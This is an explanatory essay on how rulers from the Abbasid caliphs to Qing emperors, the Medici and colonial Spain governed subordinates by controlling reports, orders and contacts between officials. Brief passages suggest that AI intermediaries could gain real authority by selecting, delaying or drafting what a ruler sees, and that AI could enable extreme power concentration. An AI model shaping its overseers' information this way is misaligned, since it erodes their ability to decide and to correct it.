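# How control of information lets a central power govern subordinate institutions, from early states to advanced AI

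## What it means to control an institution through information

Control through information is a way of governing organisations that know more about their own work than the people in charge do. The centre manages what these organisations report, what they learn from above, and what they can say to one another. The centre is the actor that claims authority over the others, such as a ruler, a party leadership, a national government or a head office. A subordinate institution is a body under the centre that does work the centre needs, such as a province, a ministry, a court or a branch. Under this kind of control, the subordinate institution continues to collect taxes or judge cases, but the important decisions move to the centre.

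The Abbasid caliph al-Mansur, who ruled from 754 to 775 and founded Baghdad, is a convenient example because the stories about him are specific. According to the historian al-Tabari, in *Al-Mansur and al-Mahdi*, the postmasters in every outlying district wrote to the caliph twice a day, after the sunset prayer about the day's events and at the morning prayer about the night's. They reported the prices of wheat and other foods, the judge's rulings, the governor's actions and the money that had come into the treasury. Al-Mansur did nothing if prices looked normal, but if one had changed, he wrote to the governor and the tax collector to ask why. If he doubted a ruling, he wrote to the judge. Al-Tabari died in 923 and took these anecdotes from chains of storytellers, some of whom appear in no other source. They are better evidence of how later generations thought a capable caliph governed than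 of what al-Mansur did.

Al-Mansur's trouble with his governors was an example of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when you cannot fully see what they do or know. A distant governor might be stealing, plotting or idle without the court noticing anything unusual. The daily letters reduced this problem but did not remove it. A postmaster could report that the price of wheat had risen, but explaining whether the cause was a bad harvest or hoarding by a friend of the governor took local knowledge. Such knowledge is held by people on the spot and is hard to write down or pass on, so the caliph had to ask the men he was checking.

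This is the gap between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the power to determine the decision, which often comes from knowing more. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this distinction. In the model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he is much better informed and wants roughly what she wants, because without his information she might choose something worse. A superior with too much to review ends up approving many things she would reject if she had time to look into them. Al-Mansur had all the formal authority over the price of wheat, but a governor could gain a good part of the real authority by giving him a plausible story about the harvest.

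### What the centre gains from each flow

According to *Pre-Islamic postal systems* (Silverstein, 2009), the caliph generally used his post to send orders and decrees, and the provinces used it to report on local affairs.

Upward information is what subordinates report to the centre, and controlling it lets the centre detect disobedience. Much depends on who handles the reports. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *BARĪD*, named after the postal and intelligence service, provincial postmasters answered directly to the caliph, and a governor who rebelled would try, as one of his first acts, to arrest the postmaster. The governor of Hadramawt, in southern Arabia, lost his position because the local postmaster wrote that he was often out hunting with falcons and dogs. Silverstein stresses that such networks brought in confidential reports quickly enough for the ruler to react. In an anecdote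 from al-Tabari, al-Mansur lists the men on whom the state rests. He names a judge, a police chief and a tax chief, then bites his finger three times, sighing, before naming a head of the post who writes reliable reports about the other three.

Downward information is what the centre tells its subordinates. By controlling it, the centre can get them to carry out orders without knowing their purpose. When the caliph al-Mansur suspected the governor of Yemen of planning a revolt, he wanted to seize him and all his wealth. An officer named Ma'n ibn Za'idah proposed that the caliph secretly appoint him governor and announce only that he was going to join the existing governor. Al-Mansur wrote Ma'n's name on a diploma of appointment, told his own chamberlain the cover story and ordered him to equip Ma'n at once. On the way, Ma'n met the governor's father, who had heard the cover story and believed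 it. In Yemen, Ma'n arrested the governor, read out the diploma and took his place.

Herodotus, in his *Histories* (1920 translation), describes a more compact version of the same trick. Bagaeus, an envoy of the Persian king Darius, came to Sardis with a bundle of sealed letters and handed them one at a time to a royal scribe, who read them aloud in front of the guards of Oroetes, the governor. Bagaeus used the first letters to test how much the guards respected the king's word. The next forbade them to guard Oroetes, and they lowered their spears. The last ordered them to kill him, and they did, without having had to decide at the outset whether to join a plot.

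Lateral information is what subordinates tell one another, and a centre that controls it can prevent joint resistance. The usual means is a hub-and-spoke structure, in which each subordinate deals with the centre and hardly any deal with each other. The caliph's post partly fit this pattern. It carried private letters only rarely, so two governors who wanted to confer generally would have needed their own messengers. A ruler can also make subordinates distrust one another by secretly sending agents to draw them into disloyalty. Once this becomes known, they cannot tell a genuine fellow conspirator from an agent. Al-Tabari records a sermon in which al-Mansur boasted of having secretly sent men with money to Medina, where they induced supporters of a rival family, the Alids, to break their oath to him. He then cited the broken oaths as grounds for shedding their blood.

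All of this traffic passes through intermediaries. An intermediary is a person, an office or, lately, an AI system that selects, summarises or drafts what the centre sees and signs. The caliph al-Mansur died near Mecca in 775. In one version of his death, his chamberlain al-Rabi' dressed the body, propped it up behind a thin veil and pretended to talk with it. He then announced that the caliph supposedly wanted everyone to renew the oath to his heir, al-Mahdi, and everyone did. The details deserve little trust, because the story goes back to al-Rabi' himself and a competing account has him reading out a testament he had made up. But a living ruler who sees only what his chamberlain shows him is in a milder version of the dead caliph's position. Distance also weakens the centre's control, even when nobody is deceitful. Control loss is the share of the centre's intention that disappears as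 orders and reports pass through the levels of a hierarchy.

### Why the centre keeps the institution working

Governors are hard to watch, but rulers need them, most obviously to raise revenue. Someone has to assess and collect taxes, and an official who has done it for years knows which villages can pay. The same offices keep the roads safe and settle disputes. They also make the ruler's authority seem legitimate. People accept rulings from a judge they respect that they would resist from a soldier, and a preacher who names the caliph in the Friday sermon tells a whole town whose subjects they are.

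When a central power abolishes an institution, the institution's work either stops or passes to the centre. Replacement changes who does the work, either by putting a new person in the same office or by giving the task to a different body. Control leaves the institution and its people in place but determines what they decide. Al-Mansur's measures in Yemen and Hadramawt replaced the person in an office but kept the office, and the prospect of being replaced was a large part of what kept the other governors under control.

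Force alone is a poor substitute for control through information, because an army is itself a subordinate institution, and one with access to the treasury. The governor of Armenia once wrote to al-Mansur that his troops had mutinied, broken the treasury's locks and taken what was inside. The caliph dismissed him, reasoning that an intelligent governor would have prevented the mutiny and a strong one would have prevented the plunder, but this did not recover the money.

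Power concentration occurs when a small group gains control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share. It can go a long way before anyone outside notices, because the controlled institutions keep operating. The ruler's need for other people has usually limited it. Stead and Hobbs observe in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have had to rely on military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn against them, and that AI systems might weaken this reliance by carrying out the leader's will directly.

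### A governor who can divert 20

Suppose that an office is worth 100 to the governor who holds it, counting his salary, his standing and whatever he can expect from it later. He has an opportunity to divert 20 from the tax receipts. If the centre finds out he loses the office, though by then he has spent the 20. Honesty is worth 100 to him. Diversion is worth 20 for certain, plus 100 with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of detection. He stays honest if

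100 ≥ 20 + 100 × (1 − p),

which comes to p ≥ 0.2. The centre can leave him unwatched most of the time, so long as he faces at least a one-in-five chance that a theft will come to light.

The threshold depends on how much he has to lose. If the office is worth 200 to him, a detection rate of 0.1 is enough, but if it is worth only 50, the centre needs 0.4. Confiscation also lowers the threshold. For an office worth 100, it falls from one in five to one in six if he must also hand back the 20. A ruler can therefore keep him honest with better reports or a better-paid post, and the cheaper mix depends on what postmasters cost. Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, analyses a prince who must deter his governors from both rebellion and hidden corruption. The prince does best by deferring their rewards, up to the largest debt that they can trust him to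 pay. Over time, the officials to whom he owes so much can become an entrenched aristocracy.

The scheme has an obvious weakness, because the postmaster can be bribed. A governor about to lose an office worth 100 would pay up to 100 for a favourable report. Ma'n, who had taken Yemen by stealth, later fell under suspicion there over money that he said he had spent in the caliph's service. He sent ten men to plead for him, and when they succeeded he gave their spokesman rewards worth 100,000 dirhams. A secretary or tax collector in those years earned 300 dirhams, apparently per month, again according to al-Tabari. Pleading is different from bribery, but the sums give some idea of what a good word at court was worth to a governor.

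### Six governors out of ten

Suppose the ruler has ten such governors, and any six of them could depose him by acting together. He withholds a promised reward from one, who is angry but has no allies. He then does the same to others, one at a time. Once he has cheated six, there are enough angry governors to depose him, but none of them knows it.

Each of the six knows only his own grievance and has to guess at the others'. Suppose he thinks each of his nine colleagues independently has a three-in-ten chance of being ready to act, and he needs five of them to join him. The chance that at least five are ready is about one in ten. He would be risking an office worth 100 on those odds, so he keeps quiet, as do the other five.

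If the governors can talk to each other, they can count how many of them share a complaint instead of guessing. Even that may not be enough to make them act, since each must also believe that the others will. A complaint made at a gathering, where everyone sees everyone else hear it, is therefore more dangerous to the ruler than the same complaint sent in six private letters.

Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) defines an absolute leader in almost these terms, as someone who deals with each supporter separately, as if they could communicate with nobody but him. The supporters in the model are captains who fight for the leader, but the same logic applies to governors. A court ends this isolation because the main supporters meet there regularly. They all learn when the leader has failed to reward one of them, and even a courtier's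 unexpected absence is a sign to the rest that something is wrong.

Isolating captains from one another weakens a leader, because a captain who cannot see how the leader treats the others has to worry that he has quietly cheated some of them and now commands a smaller force than he claims. An absolute leader can therefore make believable promises to only a limited number of people. Myerson proves that, in the model, such a leader would always be better off if he could commit himself to keeping more captains, and a court that can bring him down makes that commitment possible. Al-Mansur himself did not isolate everyone. By Ma'n's account, seven hundred companions went in to see him every day.

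### Reports without the power to act on them

The calculation for the diverted 20 assumed that the governor always loses his office when he is caught. If the centre acts on only half of what it learns, the detection rate has to double, to 0.4, to deter him. If it acts on fewer than one report in five, even certain detection won't keep him honest. Information is useful to the centre only if it can also appoint, pay or punish. Bagaeus's letters worked because the guards at Sardis already took the king's orders as binding. If they had ignored the first letter, he would have been alone in a hostile palace with no way to enforce the orders.

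Sometimes the centre has power over a local official and chooses not to use it. *Local agency costs of political centralization* (Myerson, 2021) shows that an autocrat may want to keep an official who diverts resources from public services, so long as the official passes the autocrat a share. Residents may know about this, but local government will serve them only if they have some power of their own to punish the official.

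In other cases the centre could not easily do without the official it had caught. In 822 Tahir, governor of Khorasan in the east of the empire, left the name of the caliph al-Ma'mun out of the Friday sermon, which amounted to declaring revolt. The postmaster reported this to Baghdad, certain that Tahir would kill him for it, so the detection worked about as well as the centre could have hoped. Tahir died soon afterwards. Historians long believed that the caliph's vizier had poisoned him, though according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *ABU’L-ṬAYYEB ṬĀHER* there are good reasons to think that he never rebelled and died naturally. Either way, al-Ma'mun had lived in Khorasan long enough to know that Baghdad could not rule Iran directly, so he gave the province to Tahir's son, and the family held it until 873.

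## Early states and imperial China: what the ruler could see

Early states got most of their revenue from grain, and a ruler who wanted his full share had to know how much the fields could have yielded. A small delivery might mean bad weather, an idle farmer or a governor who had kept some back. In *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (2017), Mayshar, Moav and Neeman call farming transparent when someone who does not work the land can still judge how good the harvest should have been. They argue that geography made the causes of a small delivery easy to tell apart in some regions and very hard in others, and that this helps explain why Egypt had a strong central state for most of its early history and Mesopotamia did not.

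### A farmer, a harvest and a signal

The model has a ruler and a farmer who works one plot of the ruler's land. Each year the farmer decides whether to work hard. Conditions then turn out good or bad, and the plot gives a large crop only if he worked hard and conditions were good. The ruler sees the crop but not the effort or the conditions, so he cannot tell bad luck from laziness. He also gets a signal about the conditions, such as the height of a flood, and the signal is right with probability q. At q = 0.5 the signal is no better than a coin toss, and at q = 1 it is always right.

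The ruler can pay the farmer a bonus for a large crop. He can also threaten to evict the farmer if the crop is small even though the signal showed good conditions. Eviction ruins the farmer, and the ruler then has to find and train a replacement. Some hard-working farmers are also evicted, because the signal sometimes shows good conditions when they were bad. If conditions are good with probability p and the signal is correct with probability q, a hard-working farmer loses his plot in any year with probability (1 − p)(1 − q).

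Mayshar and colleagues give a numerical example. A well-worked plot yields 1.1 in good years, which come four times in five, and 0.6 in bad ones, so the average crop is 1. The farmer needs a basic wage of 0.6, of which 0.1 covers the cost of working hard. Evicting and replacing him costs the ruler two average crops. If the ruler relies on bonuses alone, the bonus must be 0.125, because the farmer earns it four times in five and needs an average of 0.1 to repay his effort. The farmer then receives 0.7 on average and the ruler keeps 0.3.

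The threat of eviction allows a smaller bonus, since a farmer who shirks now risks his future income as well. If γ is the cost of hard work and δ is the weight the farmer gives to next year's income compared with this year's (0.75 in the example), the smallest bonus that keeps him working is

(γ/p) × [1 − pqδ / (1 − δ(p + q − 2pq))].

Without the threat, the bonus is γ/p. The fraction inside the brackets is the share of the bonus that the threat saves, and it grows as the signal improves. With a poor signal, such as q = 0.7, the ruler would save about 0.06 a year in bonuses but lose 0.12 through mistaken evictions, so the threat isn't worth using. The two amounts are equal at about q = 0.84, and he evicts only when q is higher than that.

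| Accuracy of the signal | What the ruler uses | Farmer's average income | Ruler's average income | Lost through mistaken evictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.84 | Bonus only | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 |
| At about 0.84 | Bonus and eviction | 0.635 | 0.300 | 0.065 |
| 0.90 | Bonus and eviction | 0.633 | 0.327 | 0.040 |
| 1.00 | Bonus and eviction | 0.629 | 0.371 | 0 |

The farmer suffers nearly all of his loss at the threshold where the ruler begins to evict, but the ruler gains nothing at that point. The ruler gains only as his information improves further, mostly because he makes fewer mistakes. Below the threshold he never evicts anyone, and Mayshar and colleagues treat the farmer as the owner of his land in practice. On their account, the farmer has property rights because the ruler knows too little about him to use eviction.

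The model works only if the ruler keeps his word, but once the crop is in, he would rather not pay a bonus. Mayshar and colleagues answer that he faces many farmers over many years, and that if he cheated one, the others would stop believing him. But the others would have to hear about it. If he could keep his farmers as ignorant of one another as Myerson's isolated captains are, he could cheat them one at a time.

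### The governor in between

In a larger version of the model, a governor collects revenue from the farmers and passes it on to a king. The governor knows whether his district had a good year, and if it did, he can report a bad one and keep the difference. The king gets his own signal about the district, which may be much less accurate than the governor's knowledge.

Suppose the district brings in 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one. If the king's signal is poor, he does best to take 60 every year and never dismiss the governor, who keeps 40 whenever the year is good. If the signal is perfect, and the governor has the same odds and patience as the farmer above, the king can leave him with only about 12 in a good year. A governor who lied about a good year would gain 40 but lose a post whose future income is worth about 28 to him today, so 12 is just enough to keep him honest. The governor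 who could divert 20 faced the same choice, except that here the chance of detection depends on the landscape.

So a farmer's position can be very different from the governor's, because it depends on what the governor can see, while the governor's depends on what the king can see.

### Egypt and Mesopotamia

The Nile flooded its valley every summer. Egyptian farmers held the water behind dikes, then drained it and sowed grain in the wet soil, which had no other source of water before the harvest. The height of the flood varied a great deal from year to year, but in any one year it affected the fields of a basin in much the same way. The court could therefore learn a lot about every district from a single measurement. Officials recorded the peak as early as the third millennium BCE, using gauges known as Nilometers. In the Middle Ages the government used these gauges to set each district's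 taxes, and Mayshar and colleagues conjecture that the pharaohs did something similar.

Egypt's institutions fit the prediction for a well-informed king. In the early Old Kingdom, governors were appointed, could be dismissed and could not pass their posts on to their sons. After unification, cities stopped building walls and became administrative centres with little wealth of their own. The pharaoh nominally owned the land, and its farmers had no secure tenure.

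In southern Mesopotamia, the rivers ran low in autumn, when the crops needed water, and high in late spring, when a flood could ruin the harvest. Farmers depended on canals, and there was too little water for all the land. The families who controlled the canal junctions knew which fields had received water and how much those fields should have produced. A king in another city lacked this information, and because it changed from day to day, he could not easily replace the families who had it. Sharecroppers did the farming, as the model predicts for places where the local elite has good information about the harvest. More than thirty city-states resisted unification for most of two millennia.

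Sargon of Akkad conquered the Sumerian city-states in about 2350 BCE and placed royal officials beside the traditional rulers. The two groups struggled for power, and his state lasted less than two centuries. In about 2100 BCE, the kings of Ur built a heavily bureaucratic state, which lasted one century. Hammurabi built his state between 1790 and 1760 BCE, but it weakened under his heirs and was gone by about 1600.

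Farmers in northern Mesopotamia relied on rain. Rainfall and terrain varied so much from place to place that even a nearby lord could not judge a farmer's harvest. Towns there controlled the land within about 5 kilometres. Clay tablets from Nuzi, near modern Kirkuk, show that many families owned the land they worked in the mid-second millennium BCE, although rich neighbours kept acquiring it through debt.

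The fit is good, but some of it comes from how Mayshar and colleagues classify the cases. They count control over water in the south as a kind of information. A family that can cut off a farmer's water has power over him even if it knows nothing about his harvest, so the southern case might reflect control of canals as much as knowledge of harvests. The evidence on Egyptian farmers is also late. Much of it describes villages between the Middle Ages and the nineteenth century, and the surviving one-year leases come from the Saite period, in the seventh and sixth centuries BCE. The model gives the ruler a monopoly of force and leaves out war.

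A rival explanation is that deserts on both sides of the Nile kept peasants from leaving, so even a badly informed king could have taxed them easily. Mayshar and colleagues reply that this cannot explain the difference between northern and southern Mesopotamia. But they concede that grain was easier to move to the capital by boat in Egypt and southern Mesopotamia than overland in the north. With only three regions to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of the king's information from the effect of easier transport.

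Evidence from elsewhere offers limited support. Mayshar and colleagues cite a study by Thilo Huning and Fabian Wahl, who found that territories in medieval Germany were larger where soil quality was easier to observe. They also cite Raul Sanchez de la Sierra's work on mining in eastern Congo. Coltan is a bulky ore that miners cannot easily hide. When its price rose, one armed group in each area took control and the fighting stopped. A rise in the price of gold, which is easy to hide, had no such effect.

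### Rulers who had to ask

A ruler who can't see what his people produce can also ask them. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, argue that this is one reason so many societies had councils that governed with a leader. If the leader demanded too little, he lost revenue, and if he demanded too much, people might revolt or leave. A council could tell him what people could pay.

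Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, adds that council members could have influence without a veto because they knew more about production than the ruler did, which gave them real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. They had some reason to be truthful as long as they and the ruler wanted protection from the same enemies and preferred a settlement to a fight.

The data come from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a collection of societies that anthropologists have coded for features such as the presence of a council. About 60 per cent of the societies in the main analysis had a council, either locally or at the centre. To measure how hard production was to judge, Ahmed and Stasavage took estimates of the calories that land could yield without irrigation and calculated how much they varied among nine neighbouring squares, each about 10 kilometres wide. Where the variation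 is high, one village's harvest is a poor guide to the next village's.

Councils were more common where the land varied more. Ahmed and Stasavage's estimates for 158 societies, in the *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix*, imply that each doubling of variability made a council roughly four percentage points more likely. The link holds when they account for food scarcity and food sharing, which a council might also exist to manage. They also find that when crops crossed the Atlantic after 1492 and changed what each place could grow, societies whose land became more varied as a result were more likely to have councils. The change matters because a ruler could eventually learn a fixed pattern of good and bad soil and then do without the council.

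The result is not very robust, though. When Ahmed and Stasavage compare only societies with the same principal crop, the estimate falls from 0.064 to 0.052 and is no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample shrinks to 128. The link is strong in the eastern Americas and absent in Africa. They expected such differences, since the ruler's ignorance should matter only where people can credibly threaten to revolt or leave, but that condition also makes the theory harder to refute. The measure also records only whether a council existed, so it would count a council that merely brought the leader news the same as one that could stop him.

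People's ability to move away may have mattered as much as information. Among the Native American groups in a separate dataset that Stasavage uses, councils were most common at population densities between one person per five square miles and one per square mile. No groups had councils above 25 people per square mile, where moving away was harder.

*The Origins of Political Institutions and Property Rights* (Benati, Guerriero and Zaina, 2022) challenges Mayshar and colleagues more directly. It follows 44 Mesopotamian polities in half-century steps from 3050 to 1750 BCE, and uses the spread of grapevines as a measure of farming that outsiders find hard to judge. Farmers' land rights grew stronger where vines spread, as Mayshar and colleagues would predict, but the division of political power did not change with the vines. Power-sharing increased when growing seasons were colder. Benati and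 colleagues argue that when farming returns were low, the elite could win farmers' cooperation only by giving them enough say over taxes and public works to be sure of a share.

Grapevines are a narrow measure, and the scores for political rights rest on fragmentary records. But this is the only one of these studies that follows the same early states over time. It supports the idea that a ruler's ignorance protects a farmer's land, but not that it gets him a seat on a council.

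### Officials as the emperor's eyes

A ruler who does not want to share power with a council can appoint officials to find out what people produce. Ahmed and Stasavage suggest that bureaucracy substituted for councils. It could also raise a lot of revenue. According to Stasavage, China's Song emperors in 1086 and the Abbasid caliphs in 850 each collected more than ten times as much, relative to the size of the economy, as the kings of England and France did around 1300. The caliphs had taken over a working tax administration from the Persian empire they conquered. Philip IV of France, who reigned until 1314, had a permanent central staff of a few dozen and had to negotiate for his taxes group by group.

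China also kept its officials from becoming local lords. Mayshar and colleagues cite the economic historian Debin Ma, who argues that emperors moved officials between provinces before they could build up the local knowledge that would have made them independent. In Egypt, the Nile had the same effect without any policy. The drawback of rotation is that an official who doesn't yet know his province has less to report. Other historians argue that the empire was too large for the court to supervise its officials closely enough to stop them extorting money, so the court kept taxes low to avoid revolts.

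All these officials sent their reports to the emperor, who could not read them all. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes three episodes in which the people around the emperor gained power as a result, and argues that AI systems could come to play a similar role. The paper is not specialist history. It relies on the official dynastic histories, which were compiled by scholar-officials who had their own quarrels with the eunuchs and ministers they described.

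In the last years of the Qin dynasty, in the third century BCE, the chancellor Zhao Gao was planning a revolt and wanted to know who would oppose him. He presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some kept silent, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted. The historian Sima Qian, who told the story about a century later, adds that everyone then feared the chancellor. The emperor could see the deer for himself, but he could no longer count on his officials to tell him about things he could not see. The officials had also watched one another give in, so each knew that he could not count on the others.

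Under the Tang dynasty, the danger came from the people who carried the documents. After the An Lushan rebellion of 755 to 763, the emperors needed to get orders to their generals quickly, and the regular bureaucracy was slow, so they turned to palace eunuchs, who served as commissioners for privy affairs. These men started as messengers but gradually began to decide which reports the emperor should see first and which could wait. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, by delaying a report. In Niu's hypothetical example, news of a famine arrives after the emperor has approved a military campaign, too late to affect that decision. The *New History of the Tang* records that the commissioners' power eventually exceeded the chancellor's.

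In 1380 the Hongwu emperor, founder of the Ming dynasty, tried to solve this problem by abolishing the post of chancellor and taking over its powers himself. The paperwork was more than one man could handle, and the Grand Secretariat developed to help with it. Its members read memorials, the written reports that officials sent to the throne, and attached to each a slip of paper with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve the slip or write his own answer, in red ink. He could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush, but to reject one he had to work through the case again and compose a reply, with dozens more waiting. The official *History of the Ming* complains that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Although the chancellor's formal authority was gone, much of the real authority had passed to the secretaries who drafted the replies.

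### Secret letters under the Qing

The Qing emperors, who took Beijing in 1644, inherited this system. An ordinary memorial passed through several offices before it reached the throne, and officials in any of them might warn the person accused. Silas Wu's *Communication and Imperial Control in China* (1970) traces how the Kangxi emperor began to bypass these offices in the 1690s. He asked a few trusted men in the provinces to write to him privately about the weather, the price of rice and the conduct of local officials. Their letters, called palace memorials, went straight to him, and he opened them himself, added his comments in red and sent them back to the writers.

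His son, the Yongzheng emperor, who ruled from 1722 to 1735, allowed many more officials to write in this way. He issued locked boxes for the letters and required the writers to return each letter after reading his comments, so that nobody could keep the comments or show them around. A province's governor, treasurer and judge could now each write to him without knowing what the others had written.

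Suppose an official has five such colleagues, and each has a one-in-five chance of reporting his misconduct. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about two in three, compared with one in five for a single postmaster. But this assumes that the colleagues decide independently. If the truth would embarrass all of them, they have the same reason to keep quiet, and five correspondents may be little more likely than one to report it.

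The palace memorials also multiplied until the emperor needed help with them. Beatrice Bartlett shows in *Monarchs and Ministers* (1991) how small groups of confidential advisers around Yongzheng grew, after his death, into a permanent Grand Council. Its members read the memorials, discussed the replies with the emperor, drafted his edicts and kept copies on file. This made the government more capable and let it keep running when the emperor was travelling or less attentive, but he now relied on ministers to handle a channel that had begun as a way around them.

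Philip Kuhn's *Soulstealers* (1990) describes how the system worked during a crisis in 1768. That spring a rumour spread in the lower Yangzi region that sorcerers were stealing people's souls by clipping the ends of men's braids. Officials there handled it as a local panic and did not tell the Qianlong emperor, although they could have written to him in secret at any time. When he heard of it from other sources in the summer, he suspected sedition, because his dynasty required Chinese men to wear the braid as a sign of submission. He rebuked the governors in private letters and demanded that they find the master sorcerers.

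They now had good reason to find some. Interrogators in Shandong extracted confessions through torture, which led to more names and more arrests in other provinces. Other officials protected themselves by reporting energetic searches that found very little. In their secret letters, officials had told the emperor nothing when silence suited them, and once he made clear what he expected, they sent him evidence of a plot that did not exist.

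On Kuhn's reading, the emperor also used the affair to shake up officials who had grown too comfortable in their routines, and for that purpose it hardly mattered whether the sorcerers were real. He called off the hunt that autumn, after his grand councillors questioned the prisoners again and the confessions proved unreliable. To find out what had happened, he had needed to have the prisoners, mostly beggars and wandering monks, brought from the provinces for his own councillors to examine. He could not check everything his governors wrote to him this way.

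## City-states and colonial empires: keeping subordinates apart, 1434 to 1914

The Qing emperor set up his system of secret correspondence so that the writers did not know what their colleagues had written to him. The supporters of the Medici, the banking family that took control of Florence in 1434, had even less to do with one another, although no rule kept them apart.

### The Medici and their supporters

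Florence was a republic in which leading families competed for short terms in office. By the late 1420s, many of them had joined either the Medici party or its opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, studied 215 elite families and had records of marriages or business ties for 92 of them, mostly from Dale Kent's history of the Medici's rise. Median family wealth was roughly 21,000 florins in each party, but the parties differed in who had ties to whom.

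The oligarchs had married into one another's families many times. The Medici's supporters were tied to the Medici by marriage or business, but they had few ties to one another and reached the rest of the elite mainly through the Medici. Padgett and Ansell measure this centralization with a score that would be 1 if every tie ran through a single family. The Medici party scores 0.36 for marriages and 0.43 for economic ties, while the oligarchs score 0.18 and 0.20. The families that the Medici married into had marriage ties to a median of two other families, compared with medians of 4.5 and 6.5 for the marriage partners of two groups of leading oligarchs.

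Padgett and Ansell cite snobbery and geography to explain why this arrangement lasted, even though the supporters could have married their children to each other and become less dependent on the Medici. The Medici married into old patrician families from other parts of the city and did business with newly risen families close to home. 14 per cent of their marriages were within their own quarter, compared with 59 per cent of their economic ties. The patricians despised the new families and seldom met them. To turn on the Medici together, the two groups would have needed to trust each other and to plan without the Medici hearing.

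In September 1434 Rinaldo degli Albizzi, the oligarchs' leader, told his supporters to bring their troops to a piazza and seize the city hall. Only some came, and they looked around, talked to one another and began to leave even as he sent for more men. The Medici's supporters gathered at once to defend the government, although Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family, was in exile in Venice and could only send instructions secretly. Unlike the governors in the earlier example, who could not depose their ruler because they could not talk to one another, Rinaldo's supporters could talk to almost anyone. But several families had a plausible claim to lead, and each conferred privately with its own relatives about what to do.

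Cosimo did not plan this. On Padgett and Ansell's account, the oligarchs had shut the new families out and declined to marry some of the weaker patricians, who had few other possible allies. Cosimo discovered only late how useful the resulting network was. He seldom gave orders or speeches and mostly answered requests, so his supporters had to guess what he wanted and try to provide it.

The evidence probably overstates the contrast somewhat. Kent identified Medici supporters mainly from letters to and from the family, so she would have missed anyone who supported the Medici through a friend. She identified the oligarchs from lists of people exiled after they lost. But the data on marriages and business ties come largely from other records, and the difference between the parties is large.

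### Spain's officials report on one another

Cosimo de' Medici could meet most of his supporters within the hour, but a letter from Madrid took months to reach Lima. The king of Spain governed his American empire through men he might never see. When an official's term ended, a judge held a review called a *residencia*, at which anyone with a grievance could bring a complaint. During the term, the crown could also send an inspector to carry out a *visita*, in which witnesses testified in secret. The crown forbade officials to open or hold back letters addressed to the king, so a bishop or a town councillor could write to him about the viceroy.

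Arndt Brendecke's *The Empirical Empire* (2016) questions how much the Spanish king learned from the reports he received. People wrote to him to gain an office or ruin a rival, and they shaped their reports accordingly. In the 1570s the Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies from Spain, sent out a printed list of fifty questions about every district, but made little use of the answers. Brendecke thinks the crown gained more from the rivalry between officials. Two officials who could each write to the king had a reason to watch each other, and each had to behave as though the other might report him.

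*Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (Myerson 2024) describes the *audiencias* in Spanish America, regional courts of professional judges with broad administrative powers. The judges acted as a group, so they could monitor one another. A town that disliked its governor's decision could appeal to the audiencia or to the king's council in Spain. The crown preferred to send judges and governors from Spain, while American-born families of Spanish descent ran the towns. In 1575 Philip II forbade audiencia judges to marry women from their own districts, to keep the judges from forming local loyalties.

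The crown undermined this policy to raise money. Mark Burkholder and D. S. Chandler show in *From Impotence to Authority* (1977) that between 1687 and 1750 it regularly sold seats on the audiencias, many to men born in America, and also sold exemptions from the marriage rule. The reviews were weak too, because the judge who held a residencia was often the official's successor, who knew that he would face one himself and had reason not to set a harsh example.

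John Leddy Phelan's *The Kingdom of Quito in the Seventeenth Century* (1967) follows one inspection. In 1624 an inquisitor from Lima arrived in Quito to investigate Antonio de Morga, the president of its audiencia, who was accused of smuggling Chinese silk, among other things. The inquisitor suspended Morga but made so many enemies that the crown recalled him and let Morga resume his post. The Council of the Indies passed sentence in 1636, the year Morga died. A punishment that a governor expects only after twelve years has to be much heavier to deter him than an immediate one. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a fine of 100 due in twelve years is worth about 56 today.

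Unlike the Medici, Spain did not isolate its officials. They wrote to each other constantly, and Myerson thinks strong states need this contact among officials. A king who defers an official's rewards to keep him honest can later save money by inventing a fault and dismissing him. The king is less likely to do this if the official has friends among the other high officials, whose trust the king also needs. Officials thousands of kilometres apart could maintain those friendships by letter.

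### Empires as wheels without rims

Several political scientists have tried to explain empires in general by who is connected to whom. Alexander Motyl's *Imperial Ends* (2001) describes an empire as a wheel with a hub and spokes but no rim, so the colonies are connected to the capital but not to one another. Nexon and Wright's *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate* (2007) adds that the capital rules through local intermediaries and has a different bargain with each colony.

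All three main versions of this theory imply that colonies will rarely revolt together. Johan Galtung's "A Structural Theory of Imperialism" (1971) gives two reasons. The colonies hardly trade or communicate with one another, and the leading people in each colony benefit from its tie to the imperial power, so those best placed to organise a revolt have the least reason to. Nexon and Wright add that the lack of ties between colonies stops a local revolt from spreading, and that the capital can move troops from quiet colonies to the one in revolt.

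They see the separate bargains as a further protection. If one colony pays a heavy tax and another supplies soldiers, they have no common complaint. But these bargains are safest when nobody can compare them, because a colony that learns of its neighbour's better terms may ask for the same. The local intermediaries also know enough about both sides to cheat either. Galtung pays more attention to bargaining power. A colony that sells nearly everything to one buyer has to accept that buyer's price, whatever the other colonies are getting.

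Britain's North American colonies began to act together after London dropped its separate bargains with them. In 1754 delegates from several colonies drew up a plan for a common government, but no colonial assembly accepted it. In 1765 Parliament gave the colonies a common grievance by imposing the same stamp tax on all of them, and within months nine colonies sent delegates to a joint protest in New York. From 1772 towns and assemblies set up committees to exchange letters about British measures, which gave the colonies some direct links with one another. When Parliament punished Massachusetts in 1774, twelve colonies sent delegates to Philadelphia to agree on a joint response.

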